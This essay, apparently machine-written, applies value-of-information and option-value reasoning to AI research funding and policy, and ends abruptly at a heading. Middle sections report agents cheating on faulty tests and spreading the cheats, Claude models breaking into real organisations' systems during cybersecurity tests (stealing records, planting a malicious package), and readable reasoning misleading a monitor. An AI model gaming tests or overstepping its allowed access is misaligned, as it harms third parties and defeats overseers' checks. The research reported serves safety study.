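The person who proposes a study often supplies the estimates, and small exaggerations multiply. If the true chance of being in time is 45% instead of 90%, the chance of changing the plan is 2.5% instead of 5%, and the improvement is 10% instead of 20%, the study is worth about $56,000 instead of $450,000, which is less than it would cost the funder.

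The chance of changing the plan is especially easy to overstate, because several things have to go right. *A model estimating the value of research influencing funders*, by the research organisation Rethink Priorities, separates the chance of finding a suitable funder, the chance that the research supports a change, and the chance that the funder makes that change. In one example from global health, a $115,000 project has a 90% chance of producing a report that justifies a change, but only a 30% chance that the funder acts on it. If the funder acts, it switches from programmes that save a year of healthy life for $1,000 to ones that do so for $100.

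On those assumptions, the research saves a year of healthy life for about $50, at the low end of the $50–100 range for charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. If the funder had a 10% chance of acting instead of 30%, the figure would be $150, and the money would do more good given directly to the charities.

Researchers can also claim credit for too much of the money. A funder might have made the same change a year later without the study. In that case, if the $50 million is spread evenly over five years, the study improves only $10 million of spending. At a 90% chance of being in time, it is worth $90,000, slightly less than it costs. Rethink Priorities' examples mostly assume about one year of credit. It treats the length of this period and the chance that the funder acts as the two inputs to its model that are hardest to estimate.

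A funder that has already compared its options carefully is less likely to find a much better plan. Changing plans also costs money, because the funder may have to make final grants to the organisations it drops and hire staff to run the new plan. The new plan could also be worse. If four in five changes improve results by 20% and the fifth makes them 20% worse, the average improvement is 12%, and the study's value at a 90% chance of being in time falls to $270,000. Rethink Priorities assumes in its examples that a funder who changes course has a 95–99% chance of moving in the right direction. That seems high for AI policy, where results are harder to measure directly than in global health.

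### Research that can pass

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains that health researchers can calculate the upper limit on research spending for each unknown separately. They can then drop any question whose complete answer would be worth less than a study costs. AI funders rarely have a model good enough for this, but they can recognise some promising kinds of research without one.

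Research into when a particular problem will arise is often still worth paying for. *Which questions can't we punt* would postpone most research on making deals with AI systems, but considers it useful to ask whether AI agents will be capable of deals before people want to make them. If that capability is many years away, a funder can spend the money for detailed research elsewhere. A better general forecast of transformative AI is usually worth less, at least to a funder who already has a firm view.

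A test that could stop a large commitment is also a good buy. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a mistake makes the $50 million plan worthless. A test that would reveal the mistake before the funder signs is worth up to $2.5 million, provided the money has an equally good use elsewhere. The funder may also be able to wait a few weeks before signing so that the answer comes in time. In the monitoring example, such a test might run programme A's prototype for a month on models trained to leave things out of their written reasoning.

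Researchers can also measure systems that people already use, without guessing what future systems will be like. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton, describes an audit with 160 ChatGPT users in five states in the last days before the US midterms. Each participant asked the same election questions twice with the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations turned on and twice with it off. Two AI models then rated the answers for partisan slant. CITP published the results on November 18, about two weeks after the vote, which was too late to help voters in that election but early enough for OpenAI to change the product before the next one.

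Finally, a quick first-pass answer can be worth having even on a question that seems safe to postpone. *Which questions can't we punt* recommends a cheap look at such questions in case they can't wait. Funders already pay for this kind of work. Rethink Priorities produced a "shallow" investigation of substandard and fake malaria drugs for Open Philanthropy between November 2022 and January 2023. If a $10,000 first pass had half the full study's chance of changing the $50 million plan and a 95% chance of finishing in time, it would be worth about $240,000. The full study would be worth more if it were likely to finish in time, but with a 20% chance of doing so, it only breaks even.

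### Covert and open persuasion

Two studies from November 2026 show what fast research can offer. One tested whether chatbots can change people's political views without telling them.

Earlier evidence was alarming. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in live text conversations. According to *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), the AI models in that study moved people's views about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did. But the researchers in these experiments put people into a persuasive conversation, which is not how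 most people use a chatbot.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested AI persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second had an unmodified chatbot, and the third had an unmodified chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

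Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these equal shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an open argument.

The result can help regulators, companies and funders decide how much to spend on protecting elections from chatbots, and what to spend it on. It weakens the case for a large programme to detect hidden persuasion in everyday assistants. Services that people visit expecting an argument, such as a campaign's own chatbot, may deserve more attention. The study appeared after the midterms but early enough to inform decisions about the 2028 presidential election.

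The study covered one kind of issue for eight weeks, and a chatbot that waits for a subject to come up may get few chances to argue. A shift of one point could still matter in a close referendum if most voters used the same assistant. The study also provides little evidence about another danger that Tadepalli describes, an AI that persuades people to act on its behalf before it can act in the world on its own. An engineer who works with a model all day can hardly avoid long conversations with it, so the 21-point result is more relevant to that danger. Even so, changing someone's opinion on economic policy is much easier than getting them to break a security rule.

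### Cheating that spreads among AI agents

The other study concerns companies that let teams of AI agents build on one another's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code to fit them. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

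Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Once an accepted cheat appeared in the team's shared record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

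Catching the cheats only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked well only if they came early. After a warning about an unlabeled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted cheat.

A company designing a system for teams of agents can use these results immediately. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes tests that the agents can't see, and making sure that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted. Vaid also recommends that developers evaluate models in groups as well as alone. These changes are probably easy to make while the design is still open, and harder once thousands of agents depend on the shared record.

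It is less certain how far the results apply to other systems. Every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied that cheat, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. A company would therefore do well to repeat the main experiment on its own model and tasks before it redesigns anything.

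The habit may also be easier to break than one would expect from the 94% figure. In one experiment, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. Starting each task with a new agent might remove much of the problem, although Vaid did not test this as a remedy.

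### What fast research misses

Fast studies tend to cover whatever is easy to measure. A persuasive conversation takes minutes, so researchers had strong results on such conversations before anyone reported the effects of eight weeks of covert argument. Eight weeks is still too short to show how years of relying on chatbots might change a country's politics. Vaid could count cheats because each problem had a test that no honest solution could pass, but nobody has such a test for a policy memo. Vaid also leaves open whether accepted cheats would cause lasting harm if they were used to train later models.

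A funder who paid only for studies that report within months would learn mainly about problems that appear that quickly. *Which questions can't we punt* makes an exception for some foundational questions, such as how entities of vastly different abilities could have healthy relationships, because answering them may take a long sequence of work that has to start now.

Speed is also wasted if nobody is waiting for the answer. In Rethink Priorities' $115,000 example, about two-fifths of the cost is staff time spent finding a funder who might use the research. If the funder had asked for the study, it would have cost about $70,000 and would probably have been more likely to change the decision. Before starting, a researcher without a client can at least ask who will make the decision, when, and what result would change their mind.

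Sometimes money does more good when it is spent on getting people to use what researchers already know. *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, a health economics review, describes a method for comparing the value of more research with the value of wider use. Suppose a safeguard would prevent 100 incidents a year if every company used it, but the companies that use it account for only 30 of those incidents. Research that made the safeguard 20% more effective would prevent another six. Persuading companies responsible for 30 more to adopt the existing version would prevent another 30. If few of the companies that run teams of agents know about Vaid's advice on hidden tests, telling them may do more good than running an eighteenth experiment.

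## What do events reveal without any research, and is it worth waiting for?

People will learn some things about AI without paying anyone to study them. When a developer releases its next model, anyone who uses it can see whether it still writes out its reasoning in readable form. Accidents, court rulings and share prices also provide *free information*, or evidence that nobody commissioned. Free information lowers the value of research that only tells people what they would soon have found out anyway, and it makes waiting more attractive, at least before an irreversible step.

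For the funder choosing between two monitors, knowing the type of world was worth 40. Suppose there is a 70% chance that a new release will settle the question before the funder has to choose. A study then helps only in the other 30% of cases, so its value falls from 40 to 12. If the study would report a year before the release, the funder could also count the benefit of knowing earlier, but not the whole value of the answer.

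Free information can also make research more valuable, because events are often hard to interpret. Suppose that with the release alone, the funder would identify the type of world correctly only 60% of the time. That is no better than backing A immediately, so the release alone is worth nothing. If preparatory work on how to interpret such evidence raised the figure to 90%, the funder could expect 90 instead of 60, and the work would be worth 30 before subtracting its cost.

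### Waiting before an irreversible step

Suppose a government can join an international agreement on AI that has no exit clause. It thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the terms are good. If they are, it gains 25 points by joining, and otherwise it loses 25. Events over the next year would show whether the terms are good, but by then the agreement would do only half as much good.

| Choice | Good terms (0.6) | Bad terms (0.4) | Expected payoff |
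|---|---|---|---|
| Sign now | 25 | −25 | 5 |
| Wait a year, offer stays open | 12.5 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Wait a year, even chance that the offer lapses | 6.25 | 0 | 3.75 |
| Sign now, with an exit that avoids half the loss | 25 | −12.5 | 10 |

Waiting is worth 7.5, compared with 5 for signing now, because the government never signs a bad agreement if it waits, even though waiting halves the gain from a good one. But if there is a 50% chance that the other countries lose interest in the meantime, waiting is worth only 3.75 and the government should sign now.

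Waiting is better only if the offer has more than a two-thirds chance of staying open. With the exponential deadlines used earlier, a one-year wait meets that test if such offers last at least about two and a half years on average.

The last row of the table adds the missing exit clause. If the government could leave after a year and avoid half the loss, signing now would be worth 10, more than waiting would be even if the offer were certain to stay open. An exit that avoided just over a quarter of the loss would be enough. *Reversibility* comes in degrees, as *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out, and it includes effects that fade when people stop sustaining them as well as effects that people can undo.

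### The economics of keeping a choice open

Two papers from 1974 established the idea. In one of them, *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness. If people leave it alone this year, they can still build on it next year, but if they build on it, they can't get the wilderness back. Arrow and Fisher showed that when people may learn more about the benefits of preservation, leaving the land alone has an extra value, which they called quasi-option value. A planner who ignores the chance to learn will miss it. Writers on AI usually call it *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. In the treaty example, it is 7.5 if the offer stays open, because a government that expected to learn nothing would gain nothing by waiting.

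Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. A government that signed the treaty because its average payoff was above zero would be making the same mistake.

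*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) applied the idea to investors and concluded that they should commit to an irreversible project only when they would lose more by deferring it than the expected value of the information they would gain by waiting. For the treaty, a year's delay would forfeit an expected 7.5 points of benefit but avoid an expected loss of 10, so the government should wait. If the offer has an even chance of lapsing, the expected benefit forfeited rises to 11.25 points, and the government should sign.

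*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* also shows that an event with uncertain long-run implications can temporarily make waiting more valuable. A shocking AI incident may likewise make it more valuable to wait before passing a law that would be hard to repeal, since legislators might learn a lot in the following weeks about what went wrong. But they may have enough votes to pass the law only during those weeks.

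OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, warns that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve our ignorance, and it treats the size of any gain as an empirical question. People who say "let's keep our options open" about AI should therefore be able to say what they expect to find out, and roughly when.

### Why expecting to learn can justify less caution

The early results apply to all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build the road. When people choose how much to do, the prospect of learning can be a reason for or against keeping options open. A 1980 theorem by the economist Larry Epstein gives a condition under which it favours keeping them open. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that this effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

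The prospect of learning can make people less careful. Suppose an AI company thinks there is an even chance that its models will try to break out of their test environment. Isolating the environment properly would cost 10. If the models do try to break out and the company has done nothing, break-outs would cost 30 over the life of the testing programme. A company that expected to learn nothing during testing would pay for isolation, because going without it would cost 15 on average.

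Now suppose the first month of testing will show whether the models break out, and that any break-outs in that month cost 4. The company can start without isolation and add it only if the models break out. That costs an average of 0.5 × (4 + 10) = 7, which is less than 10. So the company takes fewer precautions because it expects to learn, even though it can't undo the first month's damage.

This reasoning is sound as long as the first break-outs do little damage and the company notices them. If the damage would exceed 10, the company should isolate the environment from the start.

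### Evidence that only use supplies

In the treaty example, the government learned about the terms without signing. Sometimes that is impossible, because only countries that live under the terms can discover their faults. Waiting is then worth nothing. The government would do better to start at a tenth of full scale for a year, as in the one-state campaign, if the other countries allow it. With the same figures, this trial is worth 7.25, which is almost as much as waiting for free information and more than signing in full.

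*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this question to AI by modeling an economy that adopts a new technology sector by sector while society learns about its dangers. In the model, the best path is gradual and typically starts slowly before speeding up. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster technical progress calls for slower adoption. Companies that ignore part of the damage they cause others won't adopt at the right pace by themselves, and a single rule for all sectors helps but generally doesn't fully correct this.

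The answer changes if society learns mainly by using the technology. Gan mentions a 2025 paper by the economist Joshua Gans that also studies adoption while society learns about harms. When regulators can discover a harm only by watching the technology at work, earlier adoption reveals it sooner, and the case for going ahead is stronger if they can withdraw the technology afterwards. They can't withdraw models whose weights people have already downloaded. Gan also cites a 2026 paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, in which a speed limit that adapts to what people learn gives the best worst-case guarantee across different ways of learning.

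AI evaluators already rely on evidence from public use. In March 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotage. METR agreed, but said it was confident partly because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident.

Information from the use of AI systems also benefits people who took none of the risk. A company can let its rivals release first and learn from their accidents. If every company waited, nobody would learn anything this way, but that seems unlikely given the current race.

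### The cybersecurity-test incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It began looking for such incidents because OpenAI reported on July 21 that OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic started searching its records two days later. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs by the following day. The two affected organisations that it managed to reach before publishing had not noticed the break-ins.

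In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded the company's user records and deleted an account. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security firm's database.

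The bare facts showed that the test environments were not sealed and that nobody was watching them closely enough, but not why the models had behaved as they did. In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models' written reasoning described the real internet as part of a simulation. Outsiders read the incidents in much the same way. McKerchar had called the OpenAI break-out more of a containment story than an attacker story, and drew the same lessons from these incidents in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, a commentary published by the security firm Sophos the day after Anthropic's assessment.

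Anthropic withdrew that reading in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) concludes that the models had reasoned about the evidence in a biased way and had pursued their task recklessly. Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly stated that the system was real in about 1% of its steps.

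The researchers also replayed the incidents with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which it said the internet was real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It stopped uploading the package by that route only when the researchers told it outright that the host was live. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in about 69% of replays under the original conditions, and further proof that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice that access was forbidden cut the figure to 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

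Clearer evidence did not solve the problem in these experiments, as it would have if the models had been honestly mistaken. Developers therefore also have to train models to stop when they are unsure, and tell them exactly which targets they may attack. The replays are artificial, and AI graders scored most of the results, so the comparisons between conditions are more trustworthy than the exact percentages. Anthropic was also investigating itself, though it has agreed to give METR access to the records and staff for an independent investigation.

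Events sometimes reveal problems that nobody had thought to study, and one such problem affects the funder's choice of monitors. A monitor that read Mythos 5's written reasoning along with its actions flagged only about 1% of those actions, because the reasoning led it to believe that everything was simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. The funder had assumed that programme A would work as long as models kept writing out their reasoning in readable form, but here the reasoning was readable and still misled the monitor. A study of whether future models will keep writing out their reasoning could have been correct and still missed this.

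### The response

Anthropic acted before the full analysis was done, stopping all its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day the search began. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on August 31, describes what followed. The company built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test environment as they happen, moved its riskier tests to stronger isolation, and paused some of its higher-risk training for several weeks. Outside testers now have to check that an environment is sealed, confirm that the task is solvable, and state the limits as instructions ("you should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. Most of the work had resumed by the end of August, though some training environments were still awaiting review.

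Those repairs required little more than knowing that the connection had been open. Changes to training depended more on the analysis. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5 and released the one trained without certain exercises, some of which rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible. Staff found that version more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now calls the decision a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released version.

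Other organisations could learn from the incidents too. By the end of August, METR (2026) had made an initial scan of its own tests and found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party.

But finding the open internet connection this way harmed a stranger, whose database was broken into. Anthropic says that careful checks of every connection before the tests would have helped to reveal it sooner. Such a check is research that takes very little effort, and it would have taught the company the same thing without the break-in. Waiting for an accident to reveal a problem takes no research, but the harm can fall on other people.

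### Late and ambiguous evidence

Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company didn't find it until August. Its July search had missed a set of records. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found no other incidents of similar severity.

In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system. Nobody knew about this in March, when METR was reassured by weeks of public use without a major incident. METR's point still stands, since it was about the finished model in ordinary use. But the absence of known incidents is much weaker evidence of safety when nobody has searched the records.

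A seven-month delay would matter more if AI progress sped up. Gan's model uses an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that at full speed it would take 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. A warning that took seven months to surface would use up more than a third of that time. Real warnings are also unlikely to indicate the date of AGI as exactly as Cook and Corlouer's fire alarm does.

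Even people with privileged access can find the evidence hard to interpret. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but could say so only 16 weeks after that date. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure what to make of it. To avoid helping competitors, Anthropic also removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders may therefore never see the events they are waiting for to settle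 how fast AI is speeding up its own development.

Waiting can stop being worthwhile if events are ambiguous. In the treaty example, the government gained by waiting because a year's events showed whether the agreement was good. If those events point the right way only 80% of the time, the government will sometimes sign a bad agreement and sometimes reject a good one, and the value of waiting falls from 7.5 to 4. Signing now is worth 5, so it is better even if the offer is certain to stay open. The events have to point the right way about 86% of the time before waiting is worthwhile.

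For other dangers, the first clear sign would be the disaster itself. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's plan for preventing harms severe enough to damage humanity as a whole, says that developers can't wait to see such harms before deciding how to prevent them. But it also says that if AI capabilities grow without large jumps, developers can test their safeguards on each generation of models and discover wrong assumptions while the models are still fairly weak. Anthropic relies on the same hope of finding mistakes early when it describes its own incidents as "valuable warning shots".

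Shah and colleagues assume that AI will progress "without large jumps", meaning that capabilities will rise gradually with the computing power and research effort that go into them. Capabilities could still rise quickly over time. If AI systems take over much of the research, several generations of models could pass in the time it now takes to investigate one incident. The warning shots would still come before the disaster, but perhaps not early enough for anyone to work out what they meant.

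## How can a plan act now and still respond to later evidence?

Warnings may come faster than anyone can interpret them, so people can decide in advance how to respond. An *adaptive strategy* combines immediate action with a plan for changing course in response to later evidence. It needs a first action, a quantity to watch, a trigger (a reading or event that sets off the change), a prepared response, and a person or body required to carry out that response.

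The funder choosing between two monitors might begin by backing programme A, whose monitor reads models' written reasoning. Whenever developers release a new model, testers get it to break rules on purpose and measure how often A's monitor catches it. If the monitor catches less than 70% of the violations, the money goes to programme B, whose monitor reads activations. A small team keeps B's prototype working in the meantime, and the grant agreement requires the programme's director to make the switch within three months. The testers measure the catch rate rather than just checking that the reasoning is readable, because Mythos 5's reasoning was readable and still misled a monitor.

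### One plan in two futures

If the models of 2027 and 2028 still write out their reasoning and the monitor catches about 90% of the violations each time, the funder stays with A and never needs B's prototype. If the monitor instead catches only 75% with one release and 50% with the next, the director moves the money. They don't have to debate whether 50% is bad enough, because the funder decided that before the rate began to fall.

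Suppose that keeping B ready takes a tenth of the budget, and that B again loses 20% of its value by starting late.

| Plan | Type 1 (0.6) | Type 2 (0.4) | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back A and never change | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Split the money equally | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Adaptive, and the switch works | 90 | 72 | 82.8 |
| Adaptive, but the switch fails | 90 | 0 | 54 |

Splitting the money is a *robust* plan, meaning that it does tolerably well in every scenario without being changed. It has the lowest expected payoff in the table, but its payoff is never zero, and it works even if nobody notices new evidence.

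The adaptive plan beats backing A alone if the switch has more than about a 21% chance of working. For the switch to work, the trigger has to go off in time, the response has to be ready, and the director has to go through with it. If each of these has a 90% chance, the plan yields 75. If each has a 60% chance, all three happen only 22% of the time, and the plan does about as well as backing A alone.

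### Preparations that need no trigger

Some preparations are useful no matter when transformative AI arrives. Sarma and colleagues list technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways of tracking their capabilities, and forums for international coordination. These should also remain useful if a new kind of AI replaces today's, because they don't depend on a particular technology. Other policies make sense only on some timelines. Strict safety requirements for the next few years are based on an early arrival, while a wait-and-see approach to retraining workers is based on a later one. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to admit which timeline they are assuming and to name the evidence that would make them reconsider, such as AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, or AI that does more than half of AI research.

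The second would be hard to apply, because METR and Anthropic were unsure in October what their evidence on research speed meant. Sarma and colleagues want such a trigger to start a reassessment, not an automatic response. They point out that policy did not change dramatically after AI passed professional exams or beat benchmarks meant to last for years. People disagree about what a milestone means when it comes, and the right response depends on circumstances they couldn't foresee.

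This is a fair warning, but no government had promised to act when AI passed an exam, so the record is mostly evidence of what happens without a commitment. A trigger that only starts a discussion also has to come earlier than one that starts a prepared response, because reassessment takes time.

Many of these preparations would come too late on the shortest forecasts, so Sarma and colleagues advise starting immediately and prioritizing what people can do quickly. They think it would be far worse to neglect forecasting and monitoring than to do them unnecessarily, but they concede that this kind of argument, taken to extremes, can justify almost any precaution.

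### If-then commitments

AI companies already use a form of adaptive strategy called an *if-then commitment*. If a model has a certain dangerous capability, the developer will delay release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank.

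Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. A model reaches it if its advice would give that person a substantial chance, such as more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The developer may then release the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't even keep the model.

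The ideal test of whether a model could help novices build a weapon would be to let them try with it, but nobody should run that test. Researchers can set laboratory tasks with harmless substitutes, but these are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024 were quick sets of questions, which were much easier to answer than a weapon is to make. A model that did badly on them probably couldn't give novices that help, but a good score was only weak evidence that it could. Karnofsky proposes leaving a buffer by acting when the tests suggest that the capability is near.

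A buffer will sometimes trigger the response when it isn't needed. In the monitoring example, a false alarm makes the funder abandon a working programme and lose 90. Making the trigger more sensitive is worthwhile only if each extra percentage point of false alarms comes with almost two extra points of correct ones. With weapons, a false alarm may cause a few months' delay, while a missed alarm could lead to many deaths, so the buffer should be much larger.

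If-then commitments, which require safeguards once AI reaches a given capability, suit people who disagree about timelines. Those who expect the capability soon can expect the safeguards soon, and those who think it will never arrive are agreeing to little more than some tests. A commitment also gives a company's security staff a target to hire and plan for.

When Karnofsky wrote in September 2024, three companies had published detailed frameworks of this kind:

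- **OpenAI** rated models on four categories of risk after safeguards. It could release a model only if it scored "medium" or below, and develop it further only if it scored "high" or below.
- **Anthropic** defined a series of safety levels, each with stricter security and safeguards than the one before, and promised to pause if it couldn't meet them in time.
- **Google DeepMind** defined critical capability levels but decided case by case which safeguards each one called for, so its framework had triggers without fixed responses.

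Karnofsky called work on if-then commitments "experimenting and prototyping" and warned that it might be inadequate if extremely dangerous capabilities arrived within a few years. Such commitments are also a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, where people may do better to notice problems and react to them.

People can also get used to a danger before anyone writes down a trigger for responding to it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, imagines commitments people might have made in 2020, such as pausing development if AI appeared deceptive or misaligned. It argues that AI has since met or nearly met those conditions, and that companies should behave as if they had made the commitments. The author chose the conditions in hindsight, so they are weak evidence of what people would have promised. Still, the example is a good reason to write down the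 next set of triggers now.

### Google DeepMind's rule for what to postpone

Shah and colleagues use a similar approach to decide which dangers Google DeepMind should prepare for. They can't hold off until severe harm happens, and they can't prepare for everything, so they start with dangers they can foresee arising from current methods and leave more speculative ones for later.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" plans for AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It postpones work on goal drift (changes in an AI's aims over time) and any new dangers from superintelligence. It says powerful AI could plausibly arrive by 2030, so it favors safeguards that developers can add quickly to current training methods over approaches with stronger theoretical guarantees, which might not be ready in time. For misuse, it proposes forecasting when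 a model will reach each dangerous threshold and having safeguards ready by then.

This works only if AI advances without large jumps, as they assume. Otherwise, a danger from the postponed list could arrive without any intermediate models in which researchers could have discovered it first.

Since then, AI capabilities have advanced in surges rather than a single leap. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on an index combining many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview brought at least half a year's normal progress in two months.

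Neither finding refutes the assumption, which allows progress at any speed as long as computing power and research effort grow too. But the assumption seems hard to refute, because outsiders can't measure a company's research effort and AI now supplies part of it. A defender could therefore attribute almost any surge to more research. Smooth progress in general ability can also hide sudden progress in one dangerous skill. Yudkowsky, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's curve of training progress.

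A trigger needs to give enough months of warning to build a safeguard. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of the index, the company's best internal model scored 175.8 in August 2026 and 186.3 in November, a rise of 3.5 points a month. At that rate, if a safeguard takes six months to build, the trigger has to be 21 points below the dangerous level, about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later model o3. A buffer that looked generous in 2024 could now be too small. Three models from one company are weak evidence of a trend, but a developer could redo this calculation with every new model.

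### A limit on how well models predict text

A trigger can also fail because it is tied to the wrong quantity. Two AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10²⁶ training operations as the threshold for their main duties. 机器之心 reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations because training methods have improved so much. Anthropic wants the threshold lowered to 10²⁵.

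OpenAI's chief scientist proposed watching something else. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, argued for a measure of how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. The model reads a passage it has not seen before and gives a probability to each next *token*, a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average surprise:

Loss = −(1/*N*) Σᵢ log *p*(token *i* | the tokens before it)

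Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity.

A model's loss is a single number that reflects a wide range of abilities, and unlike most benchmarks it doesn't soon reach a ceiling. It might also give early signs of abilities that nobody has thought to test. Pachocki proposed "common limits" that developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI well enough, for example with a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he says he expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

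That window is close. 机器之心 reports a loss of 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased OpenAI model from November. Another drop of the same size would bring the loss to 0.703, and the new kind of monitor that is supposed to be ready by then doesn't exist yet.

Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal would require labs to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

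The companies' figures are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word, which lowers the loss per token. If two models each have a total loss of 60 on the same passage, but one divides it into 60 tokens and the other into 80, their average losses per token are 1 and 0.75. Testers could fix this by using the same passages for every company and dividing the total loss by the number of characters.

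### Kaplan's reply

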